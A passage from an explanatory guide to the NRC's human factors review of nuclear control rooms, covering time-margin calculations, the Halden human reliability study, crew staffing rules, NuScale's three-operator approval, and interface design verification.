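| Information | The level in each steam generator and its trend, reactor pressure, and confirmation that water is flowing |
| Decision-making | Whether two of the three levels are below 12%, and whether the readings are believable |
| Response | Start the injection pumps and open the relief valves before the steam generators are empty |
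| Teamwork and communication | One operator watches the levels and reports them to the supervisor |
| Workload | The crew is also trying to restore feedwater |
| Task support | The procedure for losing the steam generators as a means of cooling |
| Workplace factors | Lighting, noise and access to the controls |
| Situational factors | Stress, time pressure and any missing staff |
| Hazards | Possible injury to anyone working on equipment in the plant |

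An analyst who listed only the steps, such as "check level, start pumps, open valves", could easily overlook the decision-making and workload entries. The analyst would then have no reason to provide a trend display, or to ask who watches the levels while the rest of the crew works on the feedwater.

The applicant also identifies which tasks must follow a fixed order, which can run in parallel, and which arise only under certain conditions. For each task, it estimates the time and number of people required, and states the knowledge and abilities they need. The staffing analysis uses these estimates to set the crew size. The knowledge needed for feed and bleed deserves attention because crews from the plant in the NRC study practised the loss of feedwater only once every six years.

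For changes to an existing control room, the applicant also needs to study which features of the old interface experienced operators rely on, such as the position of a control beside its display. It also looks for notes and memory aids that operators have added, because these suggest that the old design did not fully meet their needs. The new design should either do the same job as those features or remove the need for them.

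### Comparing the time available with the time required

For important human actions, the applicant must also show that the crew can act in time. The applicant calculates the time available from an analysis of how the plant behaves in the accident, and the time required from a documented sequence of operator actions. The sequence must include mental work such as diagnosis and choosing a response, and can use only alarms, displays and controls that would work in the scenario. If the action needs extra people, the time required must include the time to call them in.

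In this illustrative calculation for feed and bleed, the time available is 30 minutes, counted from when plant conditions first require the action. The "slow" column gives a plausible time for a crew that has difficulty with that step.

| Step | Best estimate (minutes) | Slow (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the condition | 3 | 6 |
| Diagnose it | 6 | 14 |
| Work through the procedure | 5 | 9 |
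| Act | 3 | 5 |
| **Time required** | **17** | **34** |
| **Time margin** | **13** | **−4** |

The best estimates leave a margin of 13 minutes, but a crew that is slow at every step finishes 4 minutes too late. If delays in the four steps were independent, few crews would be slow at all of them. A rough way to allow for this is to square each step's extra time, add the squares and take the square root. The extra times are 3, 8, 4 and 2 minutes, which gives 9.6 minutes, so the crew would need 26.6 minutes in total and have a margin of 3.4. That margin would disappear if the plant analysis overstated the time available by just four minutes.

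Assuming that the step times are independent is also optimistic, since a crew that misreads the situation will probably be slow at several steps. The calculation still shows that better evidence about diagnosis would help most. Diagnosis contributes 64 of the 93 in the sum of squares, so timing it on a mock-up would reduce the uncertainty far more than timing the valve controls.

NUREG-0711 specifies no minimum margin. The applicant chooses how much margin to add to the time required and justifies the choice. In this example, adding 10 minutes would bring the total to 27, within the 30 available, but the applicant would have to explain why 10 minutes is enough when the slow case takes 17 minutes longer than the best estimate.

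Real crews can vary by more than this. In one scenario in the NRC study, two of the three level readings were wrong, and seven of ten crews started feed and bleed only after the steam generators were empty. These seven were 4, 6, 7, 9, 15, 17 and 24 minutes late. The crews all came from the same plant and had the same procedures and training, yet the slowest of the seven started 20 minutes after the fastest.

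The time available for an action also depends on the chosen start and end points. In one run with working instruments, the level fell from 8% to 1% between the 30th and 35th minutes. At that rate, a crew that waits for the 12% signal has eight or nine minutes before the steam generators are empty. In the study, core damage began about 25 minutes after that, on average. An applicant could claim about 9 minutes for the action if the end point is empty steam generators, or about 34 if it is the start of core damage. A reviewer should check that the time available and the time required are measured from the same moment, and that the end point matches the one assumed in the safety analysis.

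A large time margin would not have solved the main difficulty in the scenario with wrong readings. The study's analysts judged that a crew had enough time to start feed and bleed if it recognised the need. But the two faulty readings stayed at 14% and 16%, so the displays never showed the condition in the procedure, which was two levels below 12%. An estimate of three minutes to detect that condition would have been meaningless.

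#### Estimates that rely on judgement

Early in a design, there may be no control room in which to time people's actions. The NRC accepts estimates of how long actions take from interviews and surveys, operating experience, software models of human behaviour, mock-ups of controls and displays, and expert panels. When estimates depend on expert judgement, the applicant must use techniques to minimise bias and identify and assess the uncertainties.

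NUREG-0711 does not name those techniques, but another of its criteria provides one safeguard. Under it, the applicant estimates the time for small components, such as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure or starting a pump, and gives the basis for each estimate. Estimating a single pump start leaves less room for vague optimism than estimating "responding to the accident". An applicant could also have experts write down their estimates separately before discussing them, give a slow case as well as a best estimate, and compare some of their answers with measured times. Experts whose employer needs the answer to be below 30 minutes should not know that limit when they make their estimates.

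### Testing predictions of human error against real crews

The list of important actions depends partly on error probabilities, and analysts seldom have enough records of real failures to calculate these directly. The NRC study tested how well analysts predict these probabilities. Fourteen licensed crews from one plant went to a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and each ran four scenarios. These were an easy and a complex version of two accidents, a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews had usable feedwater results.

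Thirteen teams of analysts used a range of HRA methods to predict the results. They had detailed descriptions of the scenarios, the procedures and the crews' training, and they estimated the probability of each of 15 defined failures. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the experimenters analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions.

Small changes in what the crews could see made a large difference to the results:

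| Action | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the steam generator with the ruptured tube | Normal indications | 1 of 14 |
| | No radiation readings, and a broken steam line | 7 of 14 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators are empty | Normal indications | 0 of 10 |
| | Two of three level readings wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Shut the backup valve behind a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Panel shows the relief valve open | 0 of 7 |
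| | Panel shows the relief valve closed | 7 of 7 |

The last pair closely resembles the fault at Three Mile Island. "Failure" often meant missing a deadline that the researchers had set more strictly than is usual in a PRA. All 14 crews eventually isolated the damaged steam generator, for example, and clearer signs of the leaking valve would have appeared after the five minutes were up. Each crew also had only three members, fewer than at their own plant, and worked on screens instead of their usual panels. The failure counts are therefore poor estimates of how often a full crew would damage a core, but they are a fair test of the predictions because the analysts knew how failure was defined.

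Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each action, the analysts' probabilities for the same action differed by up to a factor of 100 in the tube rupture scenarios and by a factor of about 10 or slightly more in the feedwater scenarios. Many of the methods underestimated the probability of failure for the hardest actions. One team gave a probability of 0.025 to the leaking-valve failure that all seven crews had, and another gave 0.02 to the isolation failure that half the crews had.

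Both of those teams used versions of a simplified method called ASEP, and both assumed that the crew needed no further diagnosis once it was following the emergency procedures. But the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the steps. The first team did include diagnosis in its feedwater analysis and identified many of the real difficulties, but there it overestimated the chance of failure, giving a probability of 0.312 to a failure that none of the seven crews in that position committed.

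None of the methods consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated error. The study therefore contradicts the assumption of some applicants and regulators that a simple method will overestimate error, so that they can safely use it to screen out unimportant actions.

The test is much weaker for easy actions. The study's analysts combined each feedwater result with a neutral starting assumption, which makes the average estimate the number of failures plus 0.5, divided by the number of runs plus 1. Seven failures in ten runs give about 0.68. No failures in ten runs give about 0.05, with a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.17, so predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 are both consistent with the data. Showing with 95% confidence that an error probability is below 0.01 would take about 300 runs without a failure. Many actions in a PRA have error probabilities of 0.01 or less, and no study of this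 size can confirm them.

The Halden comparison also could not clearly separate the quality of a method from the skill of the team using it. A follow-up was to examine that question by having several teams use the same method. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) assessed predictions against operating crews on a US plant's simulator, and a four-part series of papers that includes *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* documents both studies. The NRC has developed a newer method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce the differences between analysts. Analysts using it draw diagrams of the crew's response and model the uncertainty in time, which addresses two of the weaknesses seen at Halden, but it needs its own tests against crews before anyone can say that its numbers are better.

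*Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on digital interfaces, in which six participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks, a rate of 4.2% with a 95% range of 2.8% to 6.4%. The researchers derived a similar rate, 4% to 6%, from historical plant events. They attribute the errors mainly to mismatches between the screens and the procedures, because they found no significant difference between participants (p = 0.62). But with only 22 errors, the test could easily miss a real difference, and similar error rates among six people do not show what caused the errors. The 4.2% is also a rate per task, and a crew can correct many such errors before they matter, so an analyst could not use it in a PRA as the probability of failing to start feed and bleed.

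### How wrong estimates change the list

A wrong error probability affects the two importance measures very differently. The table repeats the earlier example with error probabilities that differ by a factor of 100, which is about the largest spread among the trimmed predictions for the tube rupture scenarios.

| Probability that the crew fails | Core damage frequency per year | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
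|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 25.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 20.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.71 | 7.4 |

Fussell-Vesely importance changes by a factor of about 30, so ranking by this measure alone could put a difficult action near the bottom because an analyst was too optimistic about it. Risk achievement worth changes much less and stays well above 2, because the calculation replaces the doubtful probability with 1. This is a good reason to list an action if it passes either test.

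Risk achievement worth still depends on the other probabilities in the sequence, and some of those are also probabilities of human error. Suppose the analysts change the example so that a crew that fails to start feed and bleed before the steam generators are empty has a second chance to start it before the core is damaged. If they assume that crews miss this second chance 1 time in 10, the first action has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.024 and a risk achievement worth of 3.4, and it stays on the list. If they assume 1 time in 100, the values fall to 0.0025 and 1.2, and the action is removed.

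In the Halden study, all seven crews that missed the first deadline started feed and bleed within the next 25 minutes, though one had only a minute to spare. Seven successes out of seven would be likely if the true probability of failure were 1 in 100, but would also happen almost half the time if it were 1 in 10. Seven crews are therefore too few to show whether the action belongs on the list. Most of the analysts had predicted more late failures because they modelled a crew that has failed once as more likely to fail again. They gave too little weight to the new information crews would get once the steam generators were empty, when the level trends became flat lines at different heights and made the faulty instruments easier to recognise.

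The deterministic route offers some protection, because a credited action stays on the list whatever its estimated probability of error. For the remaining actions, a reviewer can ask the applicant to recalculate the list with higher error probabilities, especially for second chances and for scenarios with misleading instruments, and to keep any action that crosses a threshold as a result. Keeping an extra action requires some more analysis and perhaps a test scenario. If the applicant wrongly drops an action, the designers may never examine whether the crew could see that it was necessary.

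## Setting the size and qualifications of the crew

In the staffing and qualifications element, the applicant uses the task analysis to group tasks into jobs and to work out how many people each shift needs and what qualifications they must have.

The work usually starts from a crew size chosen in advance. NRC guidance suggests taking the staffing of a predecessor plant and adjusting it for the new design, though a company may also start from a goal of employing fewer people. The applicant reports the initial number and the reasons for it, along with the final number and the test results that support it.

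### From tasks to jobs

The applicant assigns every task to a position, such as reactor operator or control room supervisor, and then looks at everything that has landed on each position. A job can be impossible even if each task in it is easy. This illustrative example shows a supervisor's work during the first half hour after a reactor loses its feedwater:

| Supervisor's task | Minutes 0–10 | Minutes 10–20 | Minutes 20–30 |
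|---|---|---|---|
| Directing the crew through the procedure | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Assessing and declaring the emergency | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Telephone calls | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total minutes of work** | **5** | **14** | **7** |

The supervisor's 26 minutes of work would fit in the 30 minutes available, but 14 minutes of it falls in the middle ten. Giving the telephone calls to someone else reduces the work in that period to 10 minutes, which still leaves no time to think or correct a mistake. If a second person also takes over the emergency declaration, the supervisor has 6 minutes of work in those ten. That second person must be qualified to declare an emergency, so the overload affects the qualifications the crew needs as well as its size.

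Adding up minutes of work doesn't show whether people can keep track of what is happening, so NUREG-0711 also tells the applicant to consider each person's situation awareness within their area of responsibility. Situation awareness means understanding the plant's present condition and where it is heading. Teamwork also affects staffing, because if one operator has to check another's action before it takes effect, both must be free at the same time.

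The applicant revises the jobs as the other elements produce results. Operating experience may show that crews at an earlier plant were short-staffed during start-up. Procedure writers may find that the crew has to follow two procedures at once, and trainers may find that it has difficulty coordinating. The applicant also has to account for work outside the control room. For example, operators who belong to the fire brigade cannot run the reactor while they fight a fire.

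### The legal minimum

The analysis cannot simply produce any number, because 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets a minimum number of licensed operators on site for each shift. An operator's licence allows its holder to work the reactor's controls. A senior operator's licence also allows its holder to direct other licensed operators. For plants with one control room, the minimums are:

| Reactors operating | One-unit plant | Two-unit plant |
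|---|---|---|
| None | 1 senior operator, 1 operator | 1 senior operator, 2 operators |
| One | 2 senior operators, 2 operators | 2 senior operators, 3 operators |
| Two | Not applicable | 2 senior operators, 3 operators |

While a reactor is operating, a senior operator must be in the control room, and each fuelled unit must have a licensed person at its controls.

The NRC licenses operators individually under 10 CFR Part 55. Each candidate completes the plant's training programme and passes a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test that includes the plant simulator. The licence lasts six years. To keep it, the operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass regular requalification tests.

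Limits on working hours determine how many licensed people a plant must employ to fill those positions. Under the limits the NRC adopted in 2008 in Part 26, an operator may work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. Operators normally get at least 10 hours off between shifts and 34 hours off in any nine-day period. On 12-hour shifts, they must also average at least two and a half days off a week, so they work at most 54 hours a week on average.

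Covering one position for all 168 hours of the week, at 54 hours per person, takes at least 168 ÷ 54 = 3.1 people. A one-unit plant with four licensed positions needs 12.4 people, rounded up to 13, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Cutting one position saves at least three salaries, which is one reason reactor companies want smaller crews. The pending rewrite of Title 10 could change any of these figures.

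### Asking to run with fewer people

A plant that wants fewer licensed operators than the rule requires must ask for an exemption. Under the general test in 10 CFR 50.12, an exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be justified by special circumstances. NRC staff review staffing exemptions using NUREG-1791 (2005), whose technical basis is NUREG/CR-6838. They ask whether the proposed crew would keep the public about as safe as a crew that complied with the rule.

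The applicant first describes its concept of operations: how many people are on shift, what each one does, how they work with the automation and each other, and how control passes between the automation and the crew. This is hard to describe clearly. In an NRC meeting transcript, a committee member says that many of the members found it "quite confusing" who did what in NuScale's six-person crew (discussed below).

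The applicant then identifies the conditions that would be hardest for the smaller crew and builds test scenarios around them. A realistic scenario needs three kinds of work:

- **Primary tasks**, which the crew cannot ignore, such as restoring cooling.
- **Dependent tasks**, which support a primary task, such as sending someone to check a pump.
- **Independent tasks**, which the crew can postpone, such as routine paperwork.

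Without the dependent and independent tasks, the scenario would understate how busy the crew would be on a real shift. Finally, the applicant runs the scenarios with the proposed crew in a simulator.

### Twelve reactors in one control room

The hardest test of this process so far came from NuScale Power, a US reactor company. It designed a single control room for a plant with up to twelve small reactors, called modules, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity. NuScale (2021) published its final plan, *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan*, together with the NRC's safety evaluation and the company's answers to questions from NRC staff.

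The existing staffing rule did not fit NuScale's plant. The rule's table stops at two units per control room, and the rule requires a licensed person at the controls of each fuelled unit, which would have meant up to twelve people at the controls. In September 2015, NuScale proposed six licensed operators for the whole plant.

The company could propose such a small crew because operators have little to do in an accident. The modules' safety systems are passive, and the safety analysis does not rely on operator action in any accident the plant must be designed to withstand. The risk analysis found only two important human actions, both needed only after several safety systems had failed. A single operator can perform either from the control room. In the most urgent case in the 2016 trial, an operator had about 90 minutes to add water to the containment vessel, the steel vessel around the reactor.

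NuScale tested the six-person crew in August 2016. After good results, it tried a crew of three in May 2019:

| | 2016 trial | 2019 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed crew | Shift manager, control room supervisor, shift technical adviser, three reactor operators | One person as both shift manager and supervisor, two reactor operators |
| Size of trial | Two crews, three scenarios each | Two crews, three new scenarios each |
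| Participants | Experienced operators who had also worked at NuScale | People who had taken part in NuScale's earlier tests of the complete control room |
| Training | Condensed course on the design and the interface | 260 hours in class and 120 in the simulator for the earlier tests, then 4 and 30 hours more |
| Average situation awareness score | 93% | 97% |
| Tasks with a time limit | All completed in time | All completed in time |

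The 2016 scenarios covered an urgent need to add water, a disturbance affecting several modules, and a widespread failure of automation. NuScale's engineers did not think the worst version of the automation failure could happen, but they used it because it would include many lesser failures.

### The three-person trial

NuScale built the 2019 scenarios around a first set of events that a computer picked at random from a list of high-workload tasks. In the first scenario, a module lost coolant and suffered core damage whatever the crew did. The second combined a serious accident during shutdown with problems on another module. In the third, one event affected all twelve modules, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand.

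The pass marks were based on tasks and times. For example, the supervisor had to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the fault that caused it, according to NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020). NuScale used workload and situation awareness scores to look for problems, not as pass marks.

Operators rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. On its scale of 0 to 100, the average was 21 for the first reactor operator, 13 for the second and 18 for the supervisor. The highest single score was 80, which a supervisor gave for frustration in the scenario where the crew could not save the core. Both supervisors said this scenario was very stressful. Situation awareness scores ranged from 90% to 100%.

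The crews left one administrative task unfinished. It had no time limit, and they dropped it to deal with a module in trouble. They made minor errors, mostly in communication and paperwork, but nobody operated the wrong equipment. NuScale recorded several human engineering discrepancies and put none of them in its top category, which is for problems that could affect plant safety. The public version of the report omits the number of discrepancies and the details of the scenarios as commercial secrets.

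These results are encouraging, but six successful runs are a small sample. Even if the runs were independent and equally difficult, six successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 39%. The runs weren't fully independent, because the same two crews did all six. The company also had no real NuScale plant to check its simulator against.

A rehearsal before the 2019 trial allowed a more direct comparison, because the three-person crews ran the three scenarios from 2016. They finished every timed task within its limit, reported workload similar to that of the six-person crews, and had the same average situation awareness score, 93%. They may have done as well because half of the original crew was unnecessary, but they also had more training and a newer version of the interface, either of which could have made up for the missing people. NuScale also had no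 safeguards to stop them from reading the old scenarios, although the NRC thought it unlikely that they had done so.

### What the NRC questioned

NRC staff watched recordings of the runs in August 2020 and then sent NuScale 15 questions. Three of them exposed limits in the evidence.

The first concerned a claim in the draft report that the workload in the scenarios "bounds" what operators could expect, meaning that real work would never be heavier. When the staff asked for the reasoning, NuScale changed the text to make the much weaker claim that the workload was representative of the heaviest operators might face, which is about as much as three scenarios can support.

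The staff also noticed that in some runs the supervisor was heavily occupied with telephone calls while the reactor operators were busy with the plant. If several modules are in trouble, a supervisor on the telephone is not directing the crew. The approved plan therefore assumes that someone without an operator's licence handles calls to outside agencies during an emergency.

Finally, all three operators were in the control room throughout every run, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. NuScale replied that starting a run with one operator absent would mainly have tested whether the others could call that person back. The NRC accepted the omission because two people would always be in the control room, and one operator could perform either of the important actions.

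### Removing the shift technical adviser

The three-person crew has no shift technical adviser, the engineer that US plants added to their crews after Three Mile Island. The NRC required every plant to have one by January 1980, at first as a temporary measure. In 1985 the Commission endorsed the role and said it preferred to have a senior operator with engineering expertise fill it. In 1993 NRC staff noted large improvements in training and procedures but still believed plants needed an adviser.

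NuScale reviewed each of the 32 tasks that its original analysis had listed for the adviser. It added five by splitting some of them and deleted ten as duplicates or no longer necessary, which left 27. Of these, 17 were oversight tasks that the supervisor was already responsible for, eight belonged to the emergency plan, and two were administrative notifications that the crew could delay.

The list accounts for the adviser's duties, but the adviser also gave the crew an independent view. Someone who isn't operating the plant may notice that the rest of the crew has misunderstood the situation. Under NuScale's plan, a second senior operator can offer that view, but also works as one of the two reactor operators. The NRC judged from the recordings that this person had enough time to do both.

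The NRC also asked NuScale whether it mattered that nobody on shift might have a technical degree, and NuScale said it had no impact. The staff did not think better operator training alone justified removing the adviser, but they accepted the change because of the design as a whole. The plant needs no operator action in the accidents it is designed for, the displays monitor the main safety functions automatically, and the crew has time to call an engineer.

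### The approved plan and its conditions

The NRC approved the plan on 26 May 2021. It requires one reactor operator and two senior operators on site for up to twelve modules. One senior operator must always be in the control room, with a second licensed person at the controls. NuScale's test report describes a validated crew of one senior operator and two reactor operators. The company added the second senior licence so that the supervisor could leave the control room.

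The approval does not itself exempt anyone from the rule. A company that wants to operate a NuScale plant can use the plan to support its own request, provided that:

- the safety analysis still relies on no operator actions in the accidents that the plant is designed for
- there are only two important human actions, both easy to recognise and possible for one operator to perform from the control room
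- the interface keeps the features used in the tests, including automatic monitoring of safety functions and alarms linked to procedures
- operator training covers the relevant physics and engineering, the plant itself and how to limit core damage

The owner must also assess any change to the staffing assumptions behind the tests. Besides the person who handles calls, the tests assumed a separate team to direct refuelling, a work control centre to take administrative work off the crew, and no fire-fighting or medical duties for the three operators. The three operators for twelve reactors are only the licensed part of each shift, which NuScale assumed would also include four operators without licences. NuScale counted the work of directing those four but did not test whether four were enough.

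The conditions matter because the design has continued to change. During the review, NuScale was already planning to raise each module's output from 50 to 60 megawatts, which could have created new tasks for operators. The NRC relied on the first two conditions to catch any such change. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the staffing plan among the approved reports for a later version of the plant. In their review of that version, NRC staff accepted the process for designing the control room but noted that the human factors design was not yet complete.

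### Analysis or a fixed minimum

NuScale argues that staffing should depend on the features of each design, not on numbers developed for large reactors. At its own plant, twelve people at the controls would have almost nothing to do in most accidents, and bored people monitor poorly. A fixed number can also falsely reassure, because it does not show how many of those people will have to leave the control room to fight a fire or answer the telephone.

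The argument for a fixed minimum is that analysts can only count the work they foresee. The leak at Three Mile Island, for example, did not match the crew's procedures or training. In the Halden simulator study, many expert predictions were too optimistic about the hardest actions. An extra person provides some protection against such mistakes. A fixed number is also easy for an inspector to check, and the company that pays the operators can't use successive studies to reduce it.

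In NuScale's defense, its crews faced scenarios far worse than the accidents the plant is designed for. The NRC reasoned that a crew that copes with those can also manage less serious events with fewer tasks. This is reasonable for workload but less convincing for diagnosis, because a minor fault with misleading readings can confuse a crew more than a severe accident with clear ones. At Halden, misleading instruments caused much of the difficulty. NuScale's scenarios included failures of automation and controls, but the public reports do not show whether any displays misled the crews.

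The stronger reply is that the plant leaves the crew time to respond. If no one has to act for 90 minutes, a crew of three can call for help, and extra people in the room add little. But this depends on help being available. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi disabled several reactors at once and made it hard to bring in people and equipment.

The NuScale plan combines the two approaches, since the analysis produced a number that then becomes a fixed minimum for the plant. The evidence that three operators are enough is good for the events NuScale analysed, mainly because those events require so little of the operators. The evidence is much weaker for unforeseen events, and it would have been improved by a run with misleading displays, another with no outside help, and a third with an operator missing. The approved plan lets a shift continue for up to two hours with fewer than three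 licensed operators if someone is unexpectedly absent, but neither crew in the 2019 trial had to work with two.

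## Designing the interface, procedures and training, and checking them on paper

By this stage the applicant knows what each crew member has to do and what information and controls each task needs. It uses this to design the screens, alarms, controls, procedures and training. The applicant then checks the interface against the task analysis and design guidelines before any crew runs the complete design in a simulator.

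The NRC wants applicants to settle details during design, such as how the alarm system processes its messages, because changes are much harder once formal checking has begun. An implementation plan for this element should therefore include a finished style guide, the project's own rulebook for the interface.

### What the designers start from

The earlier analyses, from operating experience to staffing, supply most of the inputs to the interface design. The task analysis gives the range, precision and units that each display needs. The staffing analysis gives the smallest and largest number of people who will use the room. The plant's instruments also limit the design, since a screen cannot show a temperature that no sensor measures.

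The applicant then writes a concept of use, a high-level account of how the crew will work with the interface. It covers, for example, whether operators share one large workstation or have their own, and what information is visible to each person and to the whole crew. These choices affect the tasks. In the feed-and-bleed example, one operator watches the water levels and reports them to the supervisor. If the levels also appear on a large shared screen, the supervisor can check them without asking.

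### From general guidelines to a style guide

The general rules for interfaces are in NUREG-0700. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), in *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, the fourth revision of that document, arrange them in four parts:

| Part | Sections |
|---|---|
| I. Basic elements | Information displays; user interaction; analog displays and controls |
| II. Systems | Alarms; safety parameter display; large panels; on-screen controls; computer-based procedures; automation; communication |
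| III. Places of work | Workstations; workplaces |
| IV. Support for people's work | Maintainability of digital systems; degraded conditions; integration of interface resources |

The section on integration is new and covers how the parts of an interface work together when a crew monitors the plant, plans and carries out a response, and coordinates its work. It also brings together the guidance on displays that several people use at once. Reviewers need guidelines about the combination as well as the parts, because an alarm can meet the guideline on colour even if the operator has to leave the alarm screen to reach the right control.

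The previous revision, NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* of 2020, gives each guideline a number, a title, a criterion and a code for its source, and adds an explanation to many. The criterion of Guideline 1.1-1, a typical example, is that "a standard display screen organization should be evident" in the location of data, controls and messages from one screen to another. The explanation adds that formats "should be consistent with accepted usage and existing user habits". Reviewers can accept a design that departs from the criterion. An appendix gives more general principles for novel designs that the detailed guidelines do not cover.

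Two designers could follow guideline 1.1-1 and put the message area in different places. The applicant's style guide has to prevent such differences with precise rules about observable features, such as the NRC's example, "Priority 1 alarms are shown in red." An applicant might turn guideline 1.1-1 into "Every screen has a message area along its bottom edge," which a checker can easily confirm. The style guide should also explain where and how to apply the rules, illustrate them, and give the source of each.

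A rule in the style guide can be precise and still be bad. For example, showing priority 1 alarms in red will not help an operator find the most urgent alarm if half the alarms in the plant have priority 1. NRC staff therefore use NUREG-0700 to review the style guide itself, because its mistakes will carry over into every later check against it.

### The control room and the other facilities

The design should make errors in important human actions unlikely, and easy to detect when they occur. Designers arrange panels around people's jobs and place items by importance, frequency of use or order of use. The interface has to work for the minimum crew and for the larger group that gathers in an accident. It also has to work at the end of a long shift and after lighting or ventilation fails. Maintenance tags should not hide the instruments.

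The applicant must also explain how staff will change the interface once the plant is running, including temporary displays that operators create for themselves. A reviewer should ask who checks these displays, because they did not exist when the applicant verified the design.

Many of the criteria for the main control room repeat requirements introduced after the Three Mile Island accident, such as those on valve position and core cooling. For these items, the applicant has to describe *how* (the NRC's emphasis) the interface presents the information. A good answer would name the sensor that detects a valve's position, the screen that shows it and the form in which it appears, rather than just say that the control room indicates valve position.

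The safety parameter display needs similar detail. NRC guidance lists five critical safety functions for the two common types of water-cooled reactor, and the applicant checks whether those functions suit its design. A gas-cooled or liquid-metal reactor may need different ones. The applicant then identifies the plant readings that show the state of each function and explains how the system combines them.

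The crew must also be able to start automatic safety systems by hand. For the critical safety functions, the control room needs manual controls and displays that are independent of and different from the normal control system, so that a single software fault cannot disable both.

The other facilities serve different people:

- The **technical support centre** houses engineers who advise the control room. They need trends and histories to work out how an accident developed, and they should be able to help without interfering with the crew.
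- Staff in the **emergency operations facility** need plant, radiation and weather data to recommend protective measures for the public. Both this facility and the support centre have a copy of the control room's safety parameter display, so that everyone discusses the same information.
- The **remote shutdown facility** allows operators to shut down the reactor from outside the control room. Its interface should be consistent with the one they normally use.
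- **Local control stations** are panels out in the plant. The applicant explains how it decided which controls to put there, and allows for conditions such as noise, heat and protective gloves, which make fine movements slower.

### When instruments and displays degrade

A display depends on a chain of sensors, software and communication links, and any of them can fail partially without the display going blank. The NRC gives the example of a degraded sensor that makes operators think the plant has a disturbance when it does not. In the Halden experiment, faulty level readings hid a real problem.

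The applicant has four tasks here, which the Halden fault can illustrate:

| Task | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Identify failures that could affect important human actions | A level sensor sticks at 14% |
| Specify how the crew will detect each failure and judge its extent | The display flags a level that stays constant although no feedwater is flowing |
| Decide what backup the crew needs | A second level measurement that does not use the same sensor |
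| Provide procedures for managing the failure and moving to the backup | A step that tells the crew which reading to use when the levels disagree |

NUREG-0700 has a matching section on degraded conditions. The NRC research behind it drew on standards, experiments, plant operating experience and failures of digital systems. The criteria concentrate on failures of automation and failures that could impair the information or controls for an important action, and do not require the applicant to foresee every fault.

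### Trying out candidate designs

Designers use two kinds of evaluation to choose between options. In one, the trade-off evaluation, they compare the options on human performance and on matters such as maintenance. When choosing between a mouse and a touch screen, for example, they would consider how long each action takes and how tired people become. They must state the relative benefits of each option and the basis for their choice.

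In a performance-based test, people try out the design. Suppose the designers cannot decide whether to show the steam generator levels as numbers or as trend lines. They could show a group of operators the same loss of feedwater in both formats and ask when two of the levels will fall below 12%. The applicant would report who took part, what equipment they used, how large their errors were, how long they took to answer, and how the result changed the design.

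Such a test needs only a mock-up of one display. It can show that operators read trends more accurately than numbers, but not whether a busy crew will look at the trend.

### Procedures and training

The task analysis also informs the procedures and training. NUREG-0711 has a chapter on each, but it gives the criteria for information only. The applicant submits material on procedures and training under Chapter 13 of the Standard Review Plan, not with the Chapter 18 material.

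Procedure writers take the sequence of actions, the information and the decision points from the task analysis. They also use the list of important human actions and the technical guidelines for emergencies. A writer's guide keeps the format and wording of the procedures consistent, as the style guide does for screens. Emergency procedures start from symptoms, such as a falling water level, so the crew can begin the right actions before identifying the cause.

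The applicant then verifies that staff can carry out each procedure. People work through the steps on a full simulator or in the plant where possible, and otherwise at a table. The applicant also considers how people will get to the procedures and use them during an event, including whether there is room to lay out paper copies.

Trainers use the task analysis to decide what people must be able to do, turn this into learning objectives, and design the training around them. They evaluate trainees during the course and revise the training after seeing how trainees perform at work. Tasks that are new, need close coordination or impose a high workload deserve special attention, as do interface features that work differently from those operators have used before. Operators also learn how instruments can degrade, how to recognise this from the displays, and how to change to a backup.

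The NRC says that the interface, procedures and training should go through a common evaluation to confirm that they work together. Reviewing them under two chapters makes this harder. Suppose a screen calls an instrument "SG 2 level" while a procedure calls it "LT-502". One reviewer could find the screen clear and another could find the procedure clear, but an operator would still have to work out that both names refer to the same instrument. Walking through the procedure with the actual screens would expose the problem.

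### Checking that everything needed is there

Once the design is complete, the applicant makes two checks on paper. A plant can have thousands of displays and controls, so the applicant first selects a sample of operating conditions and lists every item that people need in those conditions. The list includes menus and other means of moving between screens. For each item, it gives at least:

- an identifying name or number
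- the plant system and the tasks it serves
- the type of display or control and how people use it
- technical details such as units, accuracy and speed of response
- its location

The applicant adds photographs or copies of screens and confirms that the list matches the current interface.

Task support verification compares this list with the needs in the task analysis. The applicant records a human engineering discrepancy if an item is missing, if it exists but does not suit the task, or if no task needs it. Unnecessary items add clutter and can distract people from the ones they need.

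The applicant should check carefully before removing something that seems unnecessary, because the analysis may have missed a task. A counter showing how many hours a pump has run may serve no task in the analysis, but maintenance staff may rely on it.

### Checking each item against the guidelines

Design verification compares the same items with the style guide or, if the project has none, with suitable guidelines that the applicant selects from NUREG-0700. The applicant can mark an item "acceptable" only if every instance of it complies fully, and anything less is a discrepancy. The applicant also considers whether one discrepancy is a sign of others. For example, a badly chosen format on one screen is a reason to examine formats on screens outside the original sample.

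The table takes an alarm and a display for the feed-and-bleed task through both checks. The design details are illustrative.

| | Low-level alarm | Steam generator level display |
|---|---|---|
| Need in the task analysis | An alert when two of three levels fall below 12% | All three levels to the nearest 1%, with their trends |
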